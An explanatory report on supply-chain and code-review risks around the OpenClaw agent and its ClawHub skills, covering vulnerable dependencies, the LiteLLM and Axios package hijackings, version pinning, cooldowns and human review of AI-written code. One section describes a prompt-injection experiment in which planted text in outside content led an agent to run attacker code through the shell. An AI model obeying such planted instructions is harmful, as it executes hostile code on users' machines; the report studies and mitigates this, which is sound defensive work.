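Of these 1,555 skills, 78.3% were vulnerable from the day their authors published them. For the flaws that were already public at that point, the advisory was a median of 676 days old, and a fixed version was available in 98.6% of cases. In npm, by contrast, 93% of vulnerabilities entered projects before anyone had disclosed them. The 78.3% figure may include skills whose authors never chose a vulnerable version, because the scanner picks a version when the author names a package without one. Among skills whose authors specified the vulnerable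 version themselves, the share falls to 57.1%.

Of the 1,350 vulnerable dependency versions that authors had pinned exactly in Python files, 85.8% came from five people who had copied a list of everything installed on a computer into their skills. A single author put the same 127-line list into 40 skills, which accounted for 1,092 of the versions. Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerabilities that the researchers could recheck remained. Authors had upgraded or removed the dependency in 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had a new release in the meantime.

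Yet input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%), so attackers could exploit very few of these flaws. In three-quarters of the 21,012 combinations of skill and vulnerability, the skill did not import the vulnerable package when it ran. The package was there for development or testing, or the author had listed it but never used it. In other cases, the skill used the package but not the faulty part. For example, three skills triggered a warning about an image arithmetic function in the Pillow library, but none of them called it.

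Only five of the 47 skills had the kinds of flaw that matter most for an agent, such as running an attacker's code or allowing access to files that should be off limits. Three advisories accounted for 28 of the 47, and one of these concerned a crash and another an endless loop.

#### The skills' own code

The scripts authors wrote themselves were a greater risk. The scanners flagged 848 skills in which agent input might reach a command or run as code, and the manual check confirmed 315. The researchers later found 32 more in file types the original scan had skipped. One skill for business travel inserted city names and dates into system commands without checking them. Another sent excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asked it to write a short program, and ran whatever it returned, so text hidden in a book could control what ran on the reader's computer.

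In the sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code and none of 14 flaws in dependencies. This is because a skill's script receives the agent's input directly, whereas the skill usually never calls the vulnerable function in a dependency.

Ordinary dependency scanners aren't designed to look for some of the flaws found in agent skills. An estimated 910 skills had risky installation commands in the instructions that the model reads, while about 40 had them in their installation scripts. Another 22 confirmed skills printed a password or key into the agent's conversation, where a later planted instruction could retrieve it.

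#### A live agent

For the final test, the researchers gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a random sample of 200 skills flagged for flaws in their own code, along with outside content containing planted text. The agent ran the planted code with 97 of the skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, the agent put the attacker's text into a command line, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, ran it before the skill started, so the skill's flagged flaw played no part. The manual check had found no real flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

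The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that starts a program directly, without a shell. The planted code ran in only 10 cases (5.0% of the 200 skills), each time through a flaw in the skill. Agent developers can therefore block most of these attacks with this one change to the agent, without waiting for thousands of skill authors to fix their skills. The researchers recommend the change, and they advise registries to put warnings about skills' own code ahead of warnings about dependencies.

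#### How far the results reach

The number of vulnerable skills is a minimum, because the dependency scan skipped the 69.6% of npm skills that have no lockfile and the code scan covered only Python and JavaScript. The two reviewers agreed almost completely about dependencies but only moderately about code flaws, mostly because they disagreed over whether the agent or the user controls certain settings.

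The live results depend on the model, GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models people now use in agents. In a small trial, the larger GPT-4o refused planted values that were obviously code but passed on ones that looked like ordinary input. Current models probably refuse more, so 48.5% is not a good estimate for today's agents. The shell problem doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because it arises whenever an agent puts unchecked text into a command.

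The 3.0% figure is more reliable because it comes mainly from reading code, but it applies to skills, not to OpenClaw itself. The largest group of advisories with a named type concerned flaws that let an attacker crash or stall a service. Li and colleagues gave these little weight because a skill isn't a server waiting for requests. OpenClaw's Gateway runs continuously and receives outside messages, so the same flaw in one of its 300 packages could matter more.

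### When the database has no entry

A clean scan means only that nobody has published an advisory for the installed versions. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for 698 Python packages, which found that vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface and that more than half had no fix when they became public. A study cited in *Software Supply Chain Smells* found that advisories came a median of 17 days after the release of a security fix. During that time, attackers can study the fix while scanners still report nothing.

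Malware leaves much less time. Anyone who installed the malicious LiteLLM or TanStack versions within minutes of their release and then ran a scan would have got a clean result, because scanners match versions against a list of reported ones, and nobody had yet reported these. Upgrading to the newest version, the usual remedy for a vulnerability, would have installed the malware.

Databases of malicious packages try to close this gap by publishing reports faster. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that human curators check the package, affected versions and severity in each vulnerability advisory before publication. Malware advisories are published automatically, without human review, because a delay of days would help the attacker. To limit the damage from bad data, the import stops if it brings in far more reports than usual, and staff can withdraw a whole batch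 at once. Some reports are wrong, and the source of the imported reports has a folder for retracted ones.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning projects about their dependencies, used to issue malware alerts only for npm packages. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced on 28 July that the alerts now cover eight package ecosystems, including PyPI. The additional reports come from a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Projects that relied on GitHub's malware alerts therefore had no coverage of PyPI when attackers attacked LiteLLM in March and durabletask in May. Projects still have to switch the alerts on.

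Checking several databases may add less than it seems to. GitHub found that more than half of the new npm reports reaching OpenSSF's collection each month originally came from GitHub.

Developers can usually fix a vulnerability by upgrading, but upgrading isn't enough when a package matches a malware advisory, because the harmful code may already have run and copied the user's credentials. The advisory helps victims find out what happened and protects people who have not yet installed that version, but somebody has to detect the malware first, by inspecting the code or noticing damage.

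### Whether anyone maintains the package

A package may have no advisories because it is well written or because nobody examines it any more. If its maintainers have left, a newly discovered flaw may never get a fix, and an attacker who takes over their account may go unnoticed. Matching versions against advisories doesn't distinguish these cases. *Software Supply Chain Smells* proposes checking properties of a package and its metadata that affect how far people can trust and audit it, whether or not it has known vulnerabilities.

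Such checks can raise useful questions, but they are easy to misread. For example, the xz project looked actively maintained while the attacker was one of its maintainers.

*OpenClaw's Hidden Risks* (2026), a report by Exiger, which sells this kind of analysis, lists dependence on a few contributors, unclear licences deep in the dependency tree, and contributors who have also worked on repositories belonging to the Chinese company Tencent. Dependence on a few people is a reasonable concern, and licences can matter to companies. Shared contributors are weak evidence of anything, since open-source programmers commonly work on several projects, and Exiger itself says the overlap does not mean that Tencent owns OpenClaw. The report's sources also include an npm package called openclaw-pro, but the project publishes its program as openclaw, so any findings based on openclaw-pro may not apply to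 the program people install.

Vincent Koc, chief architect of OpenClaw's foundation, told GitHub that the team went through its dependencies "with a fine-tooth comb" after recent attacks. The team cut the number of dependencies in the core and built relationships with the maintainers of the rest. In an emergency, a maintainer who knows the team could warn it or answer questions quickly. But with 300 packages, the team probably can't know every maintainer.

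### What stops an OpenClaw release

OpenClaw now blocks a release only when a dependency contains known malware. A check it documented in June 2026 was stricter and could also block a release because of a vulnerability.

The current check covers the lockfiles for OpenClaw's own program and for the tools that publish it. Including the tools is sensible, since the LiteLLM attack began in the build pipeline. For each exact package version, the check searches npm's advisories and the notices that package developers have published on GitHub, which may not have reached npm yet. Each run is limited to 4,000 web requests and five minutes. If the check reaches either limit, or can't identify a package's repository, it reports partial coverage instead of a clean result. A missing or invalid lockfile fails the check.

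OpenClaw also runs a stricter audit every day, which fails when it finds an advisory or can't get the data. It alerts the maintainers but doesn't hold up their work.

The best argument for the rule is that most vulnerability alerts don't matter. If nine in ten are false, as Zhou and colleagues found, stopping releases for every alert would mostly delay them for no benefit. A new advisory could also hold back a release that fixes a serious flaw in OpenClaw itself. Developers who have to clear dozens of irrelevant alerts before each release soon start approving them without checking, including the few that deserve attention. Malware is different because any match means that someone has put hostile code into a package, whether or not OpenClaw calls a particular function in it.

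The argument against the rule is that it treats all vulnerabilities alike. A critical flaw that any incoming message could trigger would produce the same warning as a flaw in code that never runs. The policy sets no deadline for fixes and leaves maintainers to decide how urgent each finding is. Users seldom read the evidence attached to the releases they install.

The low reachability figure of 3.0% only partly supports the rule, because it was measured on skills and no comparable measurement exists for the Gateway's own packages. A better rule would also block a release when a severe vulnerability is reachable from untrusted messages and a fixed version is available. Someone would have to judge reachability, but only for the few severe findings in packages the Gateway loads. The maintainers could still override the block if the release contained a more urgent fix.

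The malware rule checks the dependency versions in OpenClaw's lockfile, but npm may install newer ones on the user's computer because the main package ships without that lockfile. If an attacker published a malicious update to a dependency, the check would correctly pass the locked version, but the user could still receive the malware. Official plugins are less exposed because most of them bundle their dependencies at the versions OpenClaw packed.

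## Pinning versions and delaying updates

npm can give OpenClaw users code that the maintainers never checked because most projects ask for a range of versions, and the installer chooses one when it runs. An installer makes that choice in four steps:

1. It reads the project's list of direct dependencies and the range of versions the project accepts for each.
2. It asks the registry which versions exist.
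3. It picks the newest version in the range. npm prefers the version labelled "latest" if the range includes it.
4. It reads that version's own list of dependencies and repeats the process until nothing is missing.

A new release can therefore reach users even if nobody has changed the program they are installing.

### Ranges and pins

JavaScript projects mostly use caret ranges. `^1.7.4` accepts 1.7.4 and any later version below 2.0.0, because SemVer requires a new major version for breaking changes. Below 1.0.0, SemVer allows breaking changes in any release, so npm treats a change to the first nonzero number as breaking. `^0.2.3` accepts 0.2.3 and any later version below 0.3.0, and `^0.0.3` accepts only 0.0.3.

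The narrower range protects against accidental breakage, but attackers can choose a version number inside it. One of the two malicious Axios versions was 0.30.4, and SafeDep's *axios Compromised* notes that this exposed projects asking for `^0.30.0`.

Python projects often use an open lower bound such as `>=1.80`, which accepts every later version, including future major versions. A pin allows only one version. A hash pin also records the SHA-256 hash of the package file, and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match.

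FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* sorts version requirements by whether they accepted the two malicious releases of 24 March 2026. The table shows what each requirement would have installed once both releases were on PyPI.

| Requirement | Version installed |
|---|---|
| `litellm` | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | The newest genuine version below 1.82 |
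| `litellm==1.80.0` | 1.80.0 |
| `litellm==1.80.0` with a hash | 1.80.0, if the file matches the hash |

For the first 13 minutes, the top three would have installed 1.82.7 instead. The malicious code in that version ran only in programs that loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started.

The upper bound in the fourth row worked partly by luck. If the attackers had also published version 1.81.99, the installer would have chosen it. The Axios attackers did publish a malicious version in each of the two series that people used.

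A pin without a hash relies on the server to return the right file for that version number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41387* (2026) describes a critical flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.22. The program did not block some environment settings that could change where package managers fetch dependencies. A server the attacker chose could then return a different file under the pinned version number, and only a hash would reveal the swap.

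Some version names can also be reassigned to different code. *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (Crosley, 2026) describes how attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags in the repository that projects use to run the Trivy scanner on GitHub Actions. Build jobs that specified a version by one of those tags ran the attackers' code, while jobs that specified the full commit hash did not.

A hash pin confirms that a file is the one somebody chose earlier, but the chosen file may itself be malicious. A developer who pinned LiteLLM 1.82.8 by its hash would have pinned the malware.

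### The packages that accepted LiteLLM's malicious versions

Many reports of the LiteLLM attack repeat FutureSearch's finding, published the day after the attack, that 88% of the packages depending on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages in PyPI's public dataset that list LiteLLM as a dependency. According to its *Have you been pwned?*, it examined the version of each package that was newest at 11:25 UTC on 24 March, before maintainers had begun to exclude the bad releases.

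| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Accepted the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Lower bound only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Upper bound above 1.82.8 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| Upper bound below 1.82.7 | 74 | 3% | No |
| Pinned to a safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages. This total counts every package equally, including any that nobody installed that morning, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. It includes the popular agent frameworks CrewAI and Browser Use, which Crosley lists with 5.9 million and 4.2 million monthly downloads. FutureSearch counted only direct dependents, so the total would be larger if it included packages that could bring in LiteLLM through another package.

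Library authors tend to leave version ranges open so that their libraries can be installed alongside others. A Python environment can hold only one version of LiteLLM, so two libraries that pin different versions can't be installed together. Library authors expect the developer of the finished application to fix the versions in a lockfile. FutureSearch likewise notes that a lockfile protects its owner's builds, but that someone who installs the owner's published library gets whatever version its range allows.

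FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two compromised versions in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure of 119,000 covers a longer period. Version 1.82.8 alone had more than six times as many downloads as any safe version. Most downloads of 1.82.8 came through pip, which takes the newest acceptable version. Safe versions were more often downloaded with uv, a newer installer that keeps a lockfile for each project.

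uv accounted for 8,901 of the 32,464 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.8, more than a quarter, although Crosley concludes that uv users rarely received it. A lockfile helps only if it already exists and the installer follows it, and neither is true when someone adds LiteLLM to a project for the first time.

### Axios, 31 March 2026

A week after the LiteLLM attack, different attackers hijacked Axios, on which about 174,000 npm packages depend. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account. The attackers approached him about two weeks before the hijacking, posing as the founder of a real company. They invited him to a fake Slack workspace, then held a video meeting that seemed to have several participants. A message in the meeting told him something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed gave the attackers remote access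 to the machine and, through it, his npm account.

The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the source code of 1.14.1 was identical to that of the genuine 1.14.0. The attackers had instead added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded a program for controlling the computer remotely. They also labelled 1.14.1 "latest", so anyone who installed Axios without naming a version received it.

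The attackers used the maintainer's account to delete warnings that users had posted on GitHub. A second maintainer could not shut them out because the stolen account had higher permissions than his own, so he contacted npm directly. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15 according to the lead maintainer's timeline, or at about 03:40 according to Datadog.

OpenClaw 2026.3.28, the current release that night, required Axios `^1.7.4`, a range that includes 1.14.1. According to a notice from the security company SlowFog, carried by the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, people who built OpenClaw from source were safe because the repository's lockfile fixed Axios at 1.13.5 and 1.13.6. SlowFog warned that people who installed the npm package during the attack may have received the malware. Pinning `openclaw@2026.3.28` did not protect them, because that pin fixes the version of OpenClaw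 but not the versions of its dependencies.

ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* reports that the company's monitoring product detected the malicious code running during OpenClaw installations on Windows and macOS. ThreatBook, which sells the product, gives no count of affected machines, so the scale is unknown.

The attack also affected repackaged copies of OpenClaw. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, named two npm packages, @shadanai/openclaw and @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot, that contained the Axios malware inside their own files. It thinks their publishers probably built them during the hours when the bad versions were available. npm's removal of Axios 1.14.1 did not affect these copies, so they needed separate advisories. GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026) advises treating @shadanai/openclaw as entirely malicious and removing it.

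SANS, a security training organisation, concluded that organisations were protected if their lockfiles pinned Axios to an earlier version or if their build systems did not run install scripts automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026) acknowledges that the attack reached several components maintained by Datadog, which sells security products.

### OpenClaw's attempt to ship its lockfile

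The Axios attack did not affect people who used OpenClaw's lockfile, but npm ignores the ordinary lockfiles of the packages it installs. Until this summer, the one exception was npm-shrinkwrap.json, a file that publishers could include in a package to fix the versions of all its dependencies. OpenClaw began including one with version 2026.5.22. If version 2026.3.28 had included one, npm would have installed the Axios versions that OpenClaw's maintainers had locked.

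OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap* explains that a shrinkwrap file stops npm from working out a fresh set of dependencies on each user's computer and lets the developers test the same set that users will receive. The tool that generated the file rejected any version missing from the reviewed lockfile. OpenClaw also warned that a locked dependency is not necessarily safe.

As a side effect, the first attempt roughly tripled the size of a fresh installation, from 335 MB in late April to 1,020.6 MB with version 2026.5.22. npm had placed 911.8 MB of dependencies in a folder inside OpenClaw's own folder, including the graphics packages for every type of computer.

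OpenClaw attributes the problem to the structure of its package rather than to the shrinkwrap file. Version 2026.5.28 supports that explanation, since it kept the file and took up 361.7 MiB (about 379 MB), close to the April size. But the last release without the file, 2026.5.20, had no large nested folder, so adding the file did trigger the problem.

npm 12 then ended the experiment. Released in July, it removed the command that creates shrinkwrap files and stopped reading them, even inside packages that already had one. OpenClaw no longer publishes the file, so people on older versions of npm have lost the protection too. The locked installation lasted less than two months for anyone who moved to npm 12 at once.

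npm's changelog suggests bundling instead, which means putting the dependencies' files in the package itself. OpenClaw does this for most of its official plugins. Plugins with large compiled components don't bundle them, and instead pin their direct dependencies to exact versions while npm resolves the rest.

Bundling the main program's 300 packages would stop npm from choosing new versions, but some dependencies come in a different compiled form for each type of computer, and every fix to a dependency would need a new OpenClaw release. A bundle also keeps whatever was available when its publisher built it, including malware, as the two repackaged copies of OpenClaw show.

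Before each release, OpenClaw still compares the versions npm selects with its reviewed lockfile and rejects any that the lockfile doesn't contain. The check doesn't cover the versions npm selects when a user installs the release later.

### What npm 12 changed about install scripts

Packages often use install scripts to compile code for the user's computer, and these scripts used to run automatically for every dependency. GitHub explains that attackers favour install scripts because the scripts can steal credentials before any program uses the malicious package.

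npm 12 does not run a dependency's scripts unless the user or project approves them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says that this also applies to packages that have no script but contain instructions for compiling native code, which npm previously followed automatically. A project's own scripts still run. npm 12 also blocks dependencies fetched from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them.

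Blocking install scripts would have stopped the Axios malware almost completely. Axios never loaded plain-crypto-js, so without its install script the package would have sat unused on the disk. It would not have affected the LiteLLM attack, in which Python itself ran the malicious code. Attackers can also get around the block by putting their code in a part of the package that the program loads.

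Some packages need their install scripts to work, and a user told that an installation is incomplete may approve everything on the list. Blocking scripts by default still helps, because an attacker who hijacks a package that never had an install script can no longer count on a newly added one running. Robert, a technical blogger, notes that pnpm had already made the same change in January 2025.

### Cooldowns

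A lockfile protects a project until someone updates the lockfile. A cooldown protects the update itself. The installer checks each package version's publication date and chooses only from versions that are at least a set number of days old.

Robert reports that pnpm has applied a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026. npm has offered one since February, but users have to turn it on. OpenClaw's developers apply a minimum age to dependencies in their repository, but that rule doesn't apply when users install the package. Someone who installs OpenClaw with npm needs to set their own cooldown, which npm also applies to the dependencies.

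A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware before the delay ends. The 2026 attacks give some idea of how long that takes.

| Attack | Time from upload to removal or public warning | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Axios | About 3 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| TanStack | About 30 minutes, to a public warning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
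| Agent Framework | 31 minutes for the first version, 8 for the second | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Trivy | Up to 4 days | Uncertain | Uncertain | Blocked for new versions |

The TanStack row is based on the assumption that npm's staff removed the files within a day of the warning. If so, a one-day delay would have blocked the first four attacks, and a three- or seven-day delay would have blocked no additional attacks.

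The effect of a delay is harder to judge for the Trivy attack. Crosley reports that the attackers published malicious versions and container images in several waves between 19 and 23 March. If the first files stayed available throughout, only the seven-day delay would have been long enough to avoid them. No delay would have reliably protected against the redirected tags, because a tool that judges age by the version number would have treated them as old releases.

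The table probably understates detection times, since it includes only detected attacks. The xz backdoor of 2024 was public for about five weeks before it was discovered, so a seven-day cooldown would not have blocked it.

Luck also helped in the LiteLLM case. According to Snyk, an engineer at FutureSearch was testing an add-on for the code editor Cursor when his computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. A bug had made the malware start copies of itself without limit. Crosley thinks that without the bug it might have run unnoticed for weeks, in which case none of the three delays would have been certain to work.

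### The case against waiting

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it delays security fixes along with malware. This matters most when a maintainer publishes a fix and its advisory on the same day, because attackers then know about the flaw while users with a cooldown are still waiting for the fix.

For most flaws, delaying updates adds less risk than it seems to. The median time between a fix and its advisory is 17 days, so a project that updates automatically with a seven-day cooldown would usually have the fix ten days before the advisory appeared. Many projects already take far longer than a week to update, as the long-known flaws in ClawHub's skills show.

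npm also lets users exempt named packages from the cooldown. It warns them when the cooldown blocks a fix that its audit command recommends, but they still have to read the warning and decide what to do.

OpenClaw published a new version about every two days between its first release and version 2.0, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept users about three releases behind. In early February 2026, when the project had three high-impact advisories in three days, the cooldown would have left users with known flaws for a week in a program that reads messages from strangers. Exempting OpenClaw while delaying its dependencies would have avoided this and still blocked the malicious Axios. But the exemption would leave users exposed if an attacker hijacked OpenClaw's own release, as happened to Microsoft's Agent Framework.

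Cooldowns can also break installations. If a new release requires a dependency version published the same day, the installer can't meet both that requirement and the cooldown, so it has to stop or fall back to an older release.

Another objection is that if everyone waits, nobody will find the malware before it runs a week later. LiteLLM is the best evidence for this, because the person who found the malware had installed it. If everyone had used a one-day cooldown, the malware might have been found a day later, after affecting just as many people.

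But people other than ordinary users also find malware. According to ThreatBook's timeline, an automated scanner flagged plain-crypto-js about six minutes after its publication. By Datadog's timeline, that was about 15 minutes before the attackers published the version of Axios that depended on it. Maintainers can also notice an attack when a release they didn't make appears on the registry under their project's name. A delay gives maintainers and the people running scanners time to act before the malicious version reaches most users.

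The Axios attack also shows why that time is useful. The scanner's warning came early, but npm took another three hours to remove the versions, and installers without a cooldown kept selecting them.

The objection would be stronger if scanners depended on reports from victims, or if attackers learned to write malware that scanners miss and that does nothing until the usual delay has passed. npm's cooldown is off by default, so many people still install new versions within minutes and take a risk that users with a cooldown avoid. pnpm's one-day default was already in force when attackers hijacked TanStack in May, and outsiders still reported the attack within half an hour.

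## Human review of code written mostly by AI

A cooldown gives people time to examine new code, but somebody still has to read it. In a code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change before it is merged into the project. Reviewers do four jobs, and tests can take over only some of that work.

| Job | What the reviewer does | What tests can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects | Looks for mistakes in the change | Catch the mistakes that somebody wrote a test for |
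| Spot malice | Asks why the change contains code that its purpose doesn't need | Very little, since malware usually leaves the normal features working |
| Spread knowledge | Learns how the new code works | Show what the code should do, but seldom why |
| Make someone answerable | Puts a name to the approval | Nothing |

Tests run a program and check that it behaves as its developers expected. The malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework kept the genuine features working, so they would probably have passed an ordinary test suite. Someone reading the code might have asked why a toolkit for building agents was collecting passwords.

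Finding defects is a smaller part of code review than people tend to assume. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which only about 15% of the changes made in reviews affected what the code did. The rest improved its structure or documentation.

Human review matters more when AI has written the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They cite an experiment in which people checked automated output more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

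### The time it would take to read OpenClaw

OpenClaw averages nearly 300 commits a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 24 hours a day, weekends included, or more than four people's full-time work at 40 hours a week. Having a second person read every change would double that.

Five minutes is more than enough to review a one-line fix but far too short for a change of several hundred lines. In their experiment, Khojah and colleagues gave engineers up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, one person would need about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work, to read the 400,000 lines that OpenClaw had early in the year. At the project's average rate, its developers would make more than 40,000 further commits in that time.

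The maintainers also have to deal with the changes they reject. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found that the project went from two pull requests a week in December to 3,400 by February. Spending five minutes on each would occupy seven full-time people. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, but the counts come from public records.

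### Steinberger's case for reading less

OpenClaw's creator doesn't try to read all the code. The summary of one of his essays on his personal website, steipete, is "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by." He was milder in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, where he said he skips "the boring parts of code". He argued that most software takes data in, changes its form, perhaps stores it, and shows it to somebody. He sees little point in reading the code for each of those steps, or for the position of a button, but he does read code that touches the database.

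When a pull request arrives, Steinberger first asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whether it understands what the contributor was trying to achieve, before considering the implementation. He then discusses better solutions with the agent, pointing it to parts of the program it hasn't looked at, and often has it rewrite a larger area. He runs the tests on his own computer and, if they pass, pushes the change straight to the main branch. If something turns out to be wrong, he usually has the agent fix it instead of reverting the change.

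He compares this to running a company, which he did before OpenClaw. His employees didn't write code the way he would have, and supervising every line would have slowed everyone down.

Steinberger makes an exception for outsiders' pull requests and looks at the code because "there could always be something malicious in it", although he expects that an agent would find it too. He also decides himself what belongs in the program. In *How OpenClaw Scaled to 1M Lines Of Vibe Code In 3 Months*, Brakalo compares snapshots of the code taken every thousand commits and credits Steinberger's move to a plugin structure in January with keeping the project manageable.

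Steinberger is right that a team receiving this many changes can't read them all with equal care. But his idea of which code is boring is flawed, because many security flaws are in code that only converts data from one form to another. For example, a ClawHub skill put city names and dates into system commands without checking them, and OpenClaw itself has had a command-injection flaw. A reviewer who skips routine code will miss flaws like these unless a test covers them.

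### Cohen's case for reading everything

Cohen (2026), who created the small rival agent NanoClaw, takes the opposite view in *Don't trust AI agents*. Cohen argues that people trust open-source code either because they trust its review process or because outsiders can read it. Nobody outside Google can read all 35 million lines of Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, but users trust Google's review process. Most other projects stay small enough for outsiders to read. Cohen thinks OpenClaw offers neither assurance, because its developers wrote it in weeks without a proper review process.

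His answer is to keep the program small. He says NanoClaw has about 3,000 lines and that a competent developer can review it in an afternoon. At the pace of participants in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the review would take about six and a half hours, so his claim is only slightly optimistic. NanoClaw accepts only bug fixes, security fixes and simplifications. Users install new features as skills. Each skill includes a working example that a coding agent merges into the user's own copy, and the user can read the added code first.

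Cohen also objects that a large program loads code for features its owner never uses, and that attackers can still reach that unused code. This criticism was fairer in February than it is now, because OpenClaw has since moved several features into plugins.

According to The New Stack, Cohen was put off OpenClaw partly because he found an outdated package of his own among its dependencies. He told VentureBeat that he normally vets a dependency by its stars, its maintainers and whether it has a proper process. These checks substitute for reading the code, so even Cohen reads only part of what he runs.

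NanoClaw relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit built around the company's coding agent Claude Code. Someone who reads all 3,000 lines of NanoClaw's code still has to trust Anthropic for the SDK, much as Chromium's users trust Google.

Small, personal copies are also harder to repair. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a blog post by a software developer, discusses a flaw that let a website take over an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw's maintainers could fix it in one place, but NanoClaw's users each have slightly different code, so a flaw may be in only some copies and no single fix will suit them all. The post also argues that generating code now costs almost nothing, while code that somebody has reviewed is worth as much as ever.

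The bigger problem is that people may not read the code even when it is short. Most people who want a personal assistant can't read TypeScript, so they depend on someone else to have read it. A NanoClaw user who adds features with an agent may have code that nobody else has seen. Cohen's approach suits programmers who will spend an afternoon reading the code.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

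Reviewers could reasonably skip the routine parts of AI-written code if agents rarely made security mistakes in them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises two attempts to measure this. In one, 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. In the other, Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with Python doing worst. Neither figure shows how often people make the same mistakes.

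The finding that newer models are no safer appears to be out of date. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites later tests in which newer models produced fewer vulnerabilities, though still a noticeable number.

In their own experiments, they gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the existing code. In one set of 96 tasks, the agent wrote a new web service in a repository that already held unrelated services. When those services were insecure, the share of results that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average than with no other services present.

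The effect was much larger in real projects. The researchers took 20 places in five C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, removed the code there and asked agents to fill the gap. On average, the agents produced secure code 35.4% less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models have the problem too. Twenty pairs of tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the average effect in ordinary work is probably smaller.

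The agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when told to be careful, but they still copied some either way. When asked to review their own insecure code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

An overlooked flaw in OpenClaw can spread, because the next agent to write something similar may use it as a model. This weakens the case for leaving routine code unread. Steinberger says he arranges the code so that agents can navigate it easily, which probably also makes existing patterns easier to copy. On the other hand, secure neighbouring code made the agents' new web services more secure, so fixing an old flaw can also improve later code.

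### "It is open source, so someone has checked it"

This common reassurance depends on five assumptions:

1. The public code is the code that users run.
2. Somebody other than the author reads it.
3. The reader is looking for security problems and can recognise them.
4. Different readers notice different things.
5. Fixes reach the user's copy.

The first assumption failed in the attack on durabletask, and the last fails whenever people don't update. The other three are about the readers.

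#### Whether anyone reads it

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other AI tools did all the reviewing for most of the rest, and only 15.9% of all the pull requests showed any sign of a person taking part.

The 61% figure is easy to misuse. When the researchers looked only at repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person had visibly taken part in about 30% of each kind. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get some kind of review, but people played a different role in it. Humans were the only reviewers for 25% of people's reviewed pull requests and 8% of agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request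 to fix a failing test.

These numbers cover only visible activity, so they exclude reviews by maintainers who read and approve a change without commenting, and include "looks good" comments from maintainers who never read it.

Projects also seem to be merging a smaller share of agents' pull requests without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects don't dominate. By that measure, the share fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Projects that did merge agents' work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, which roughly matches Steinberger's advice to sort changes by risk.

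*On Autopilot?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for merged pull requests that a person and an AI tool produced together, 79% of which had received no outside review or comment. One possible reason is that these were mostly easy tasks.

Bodkin and colleagues made the longest comparison, covering 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. It fell below 30% for accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, usually with the help of automation.

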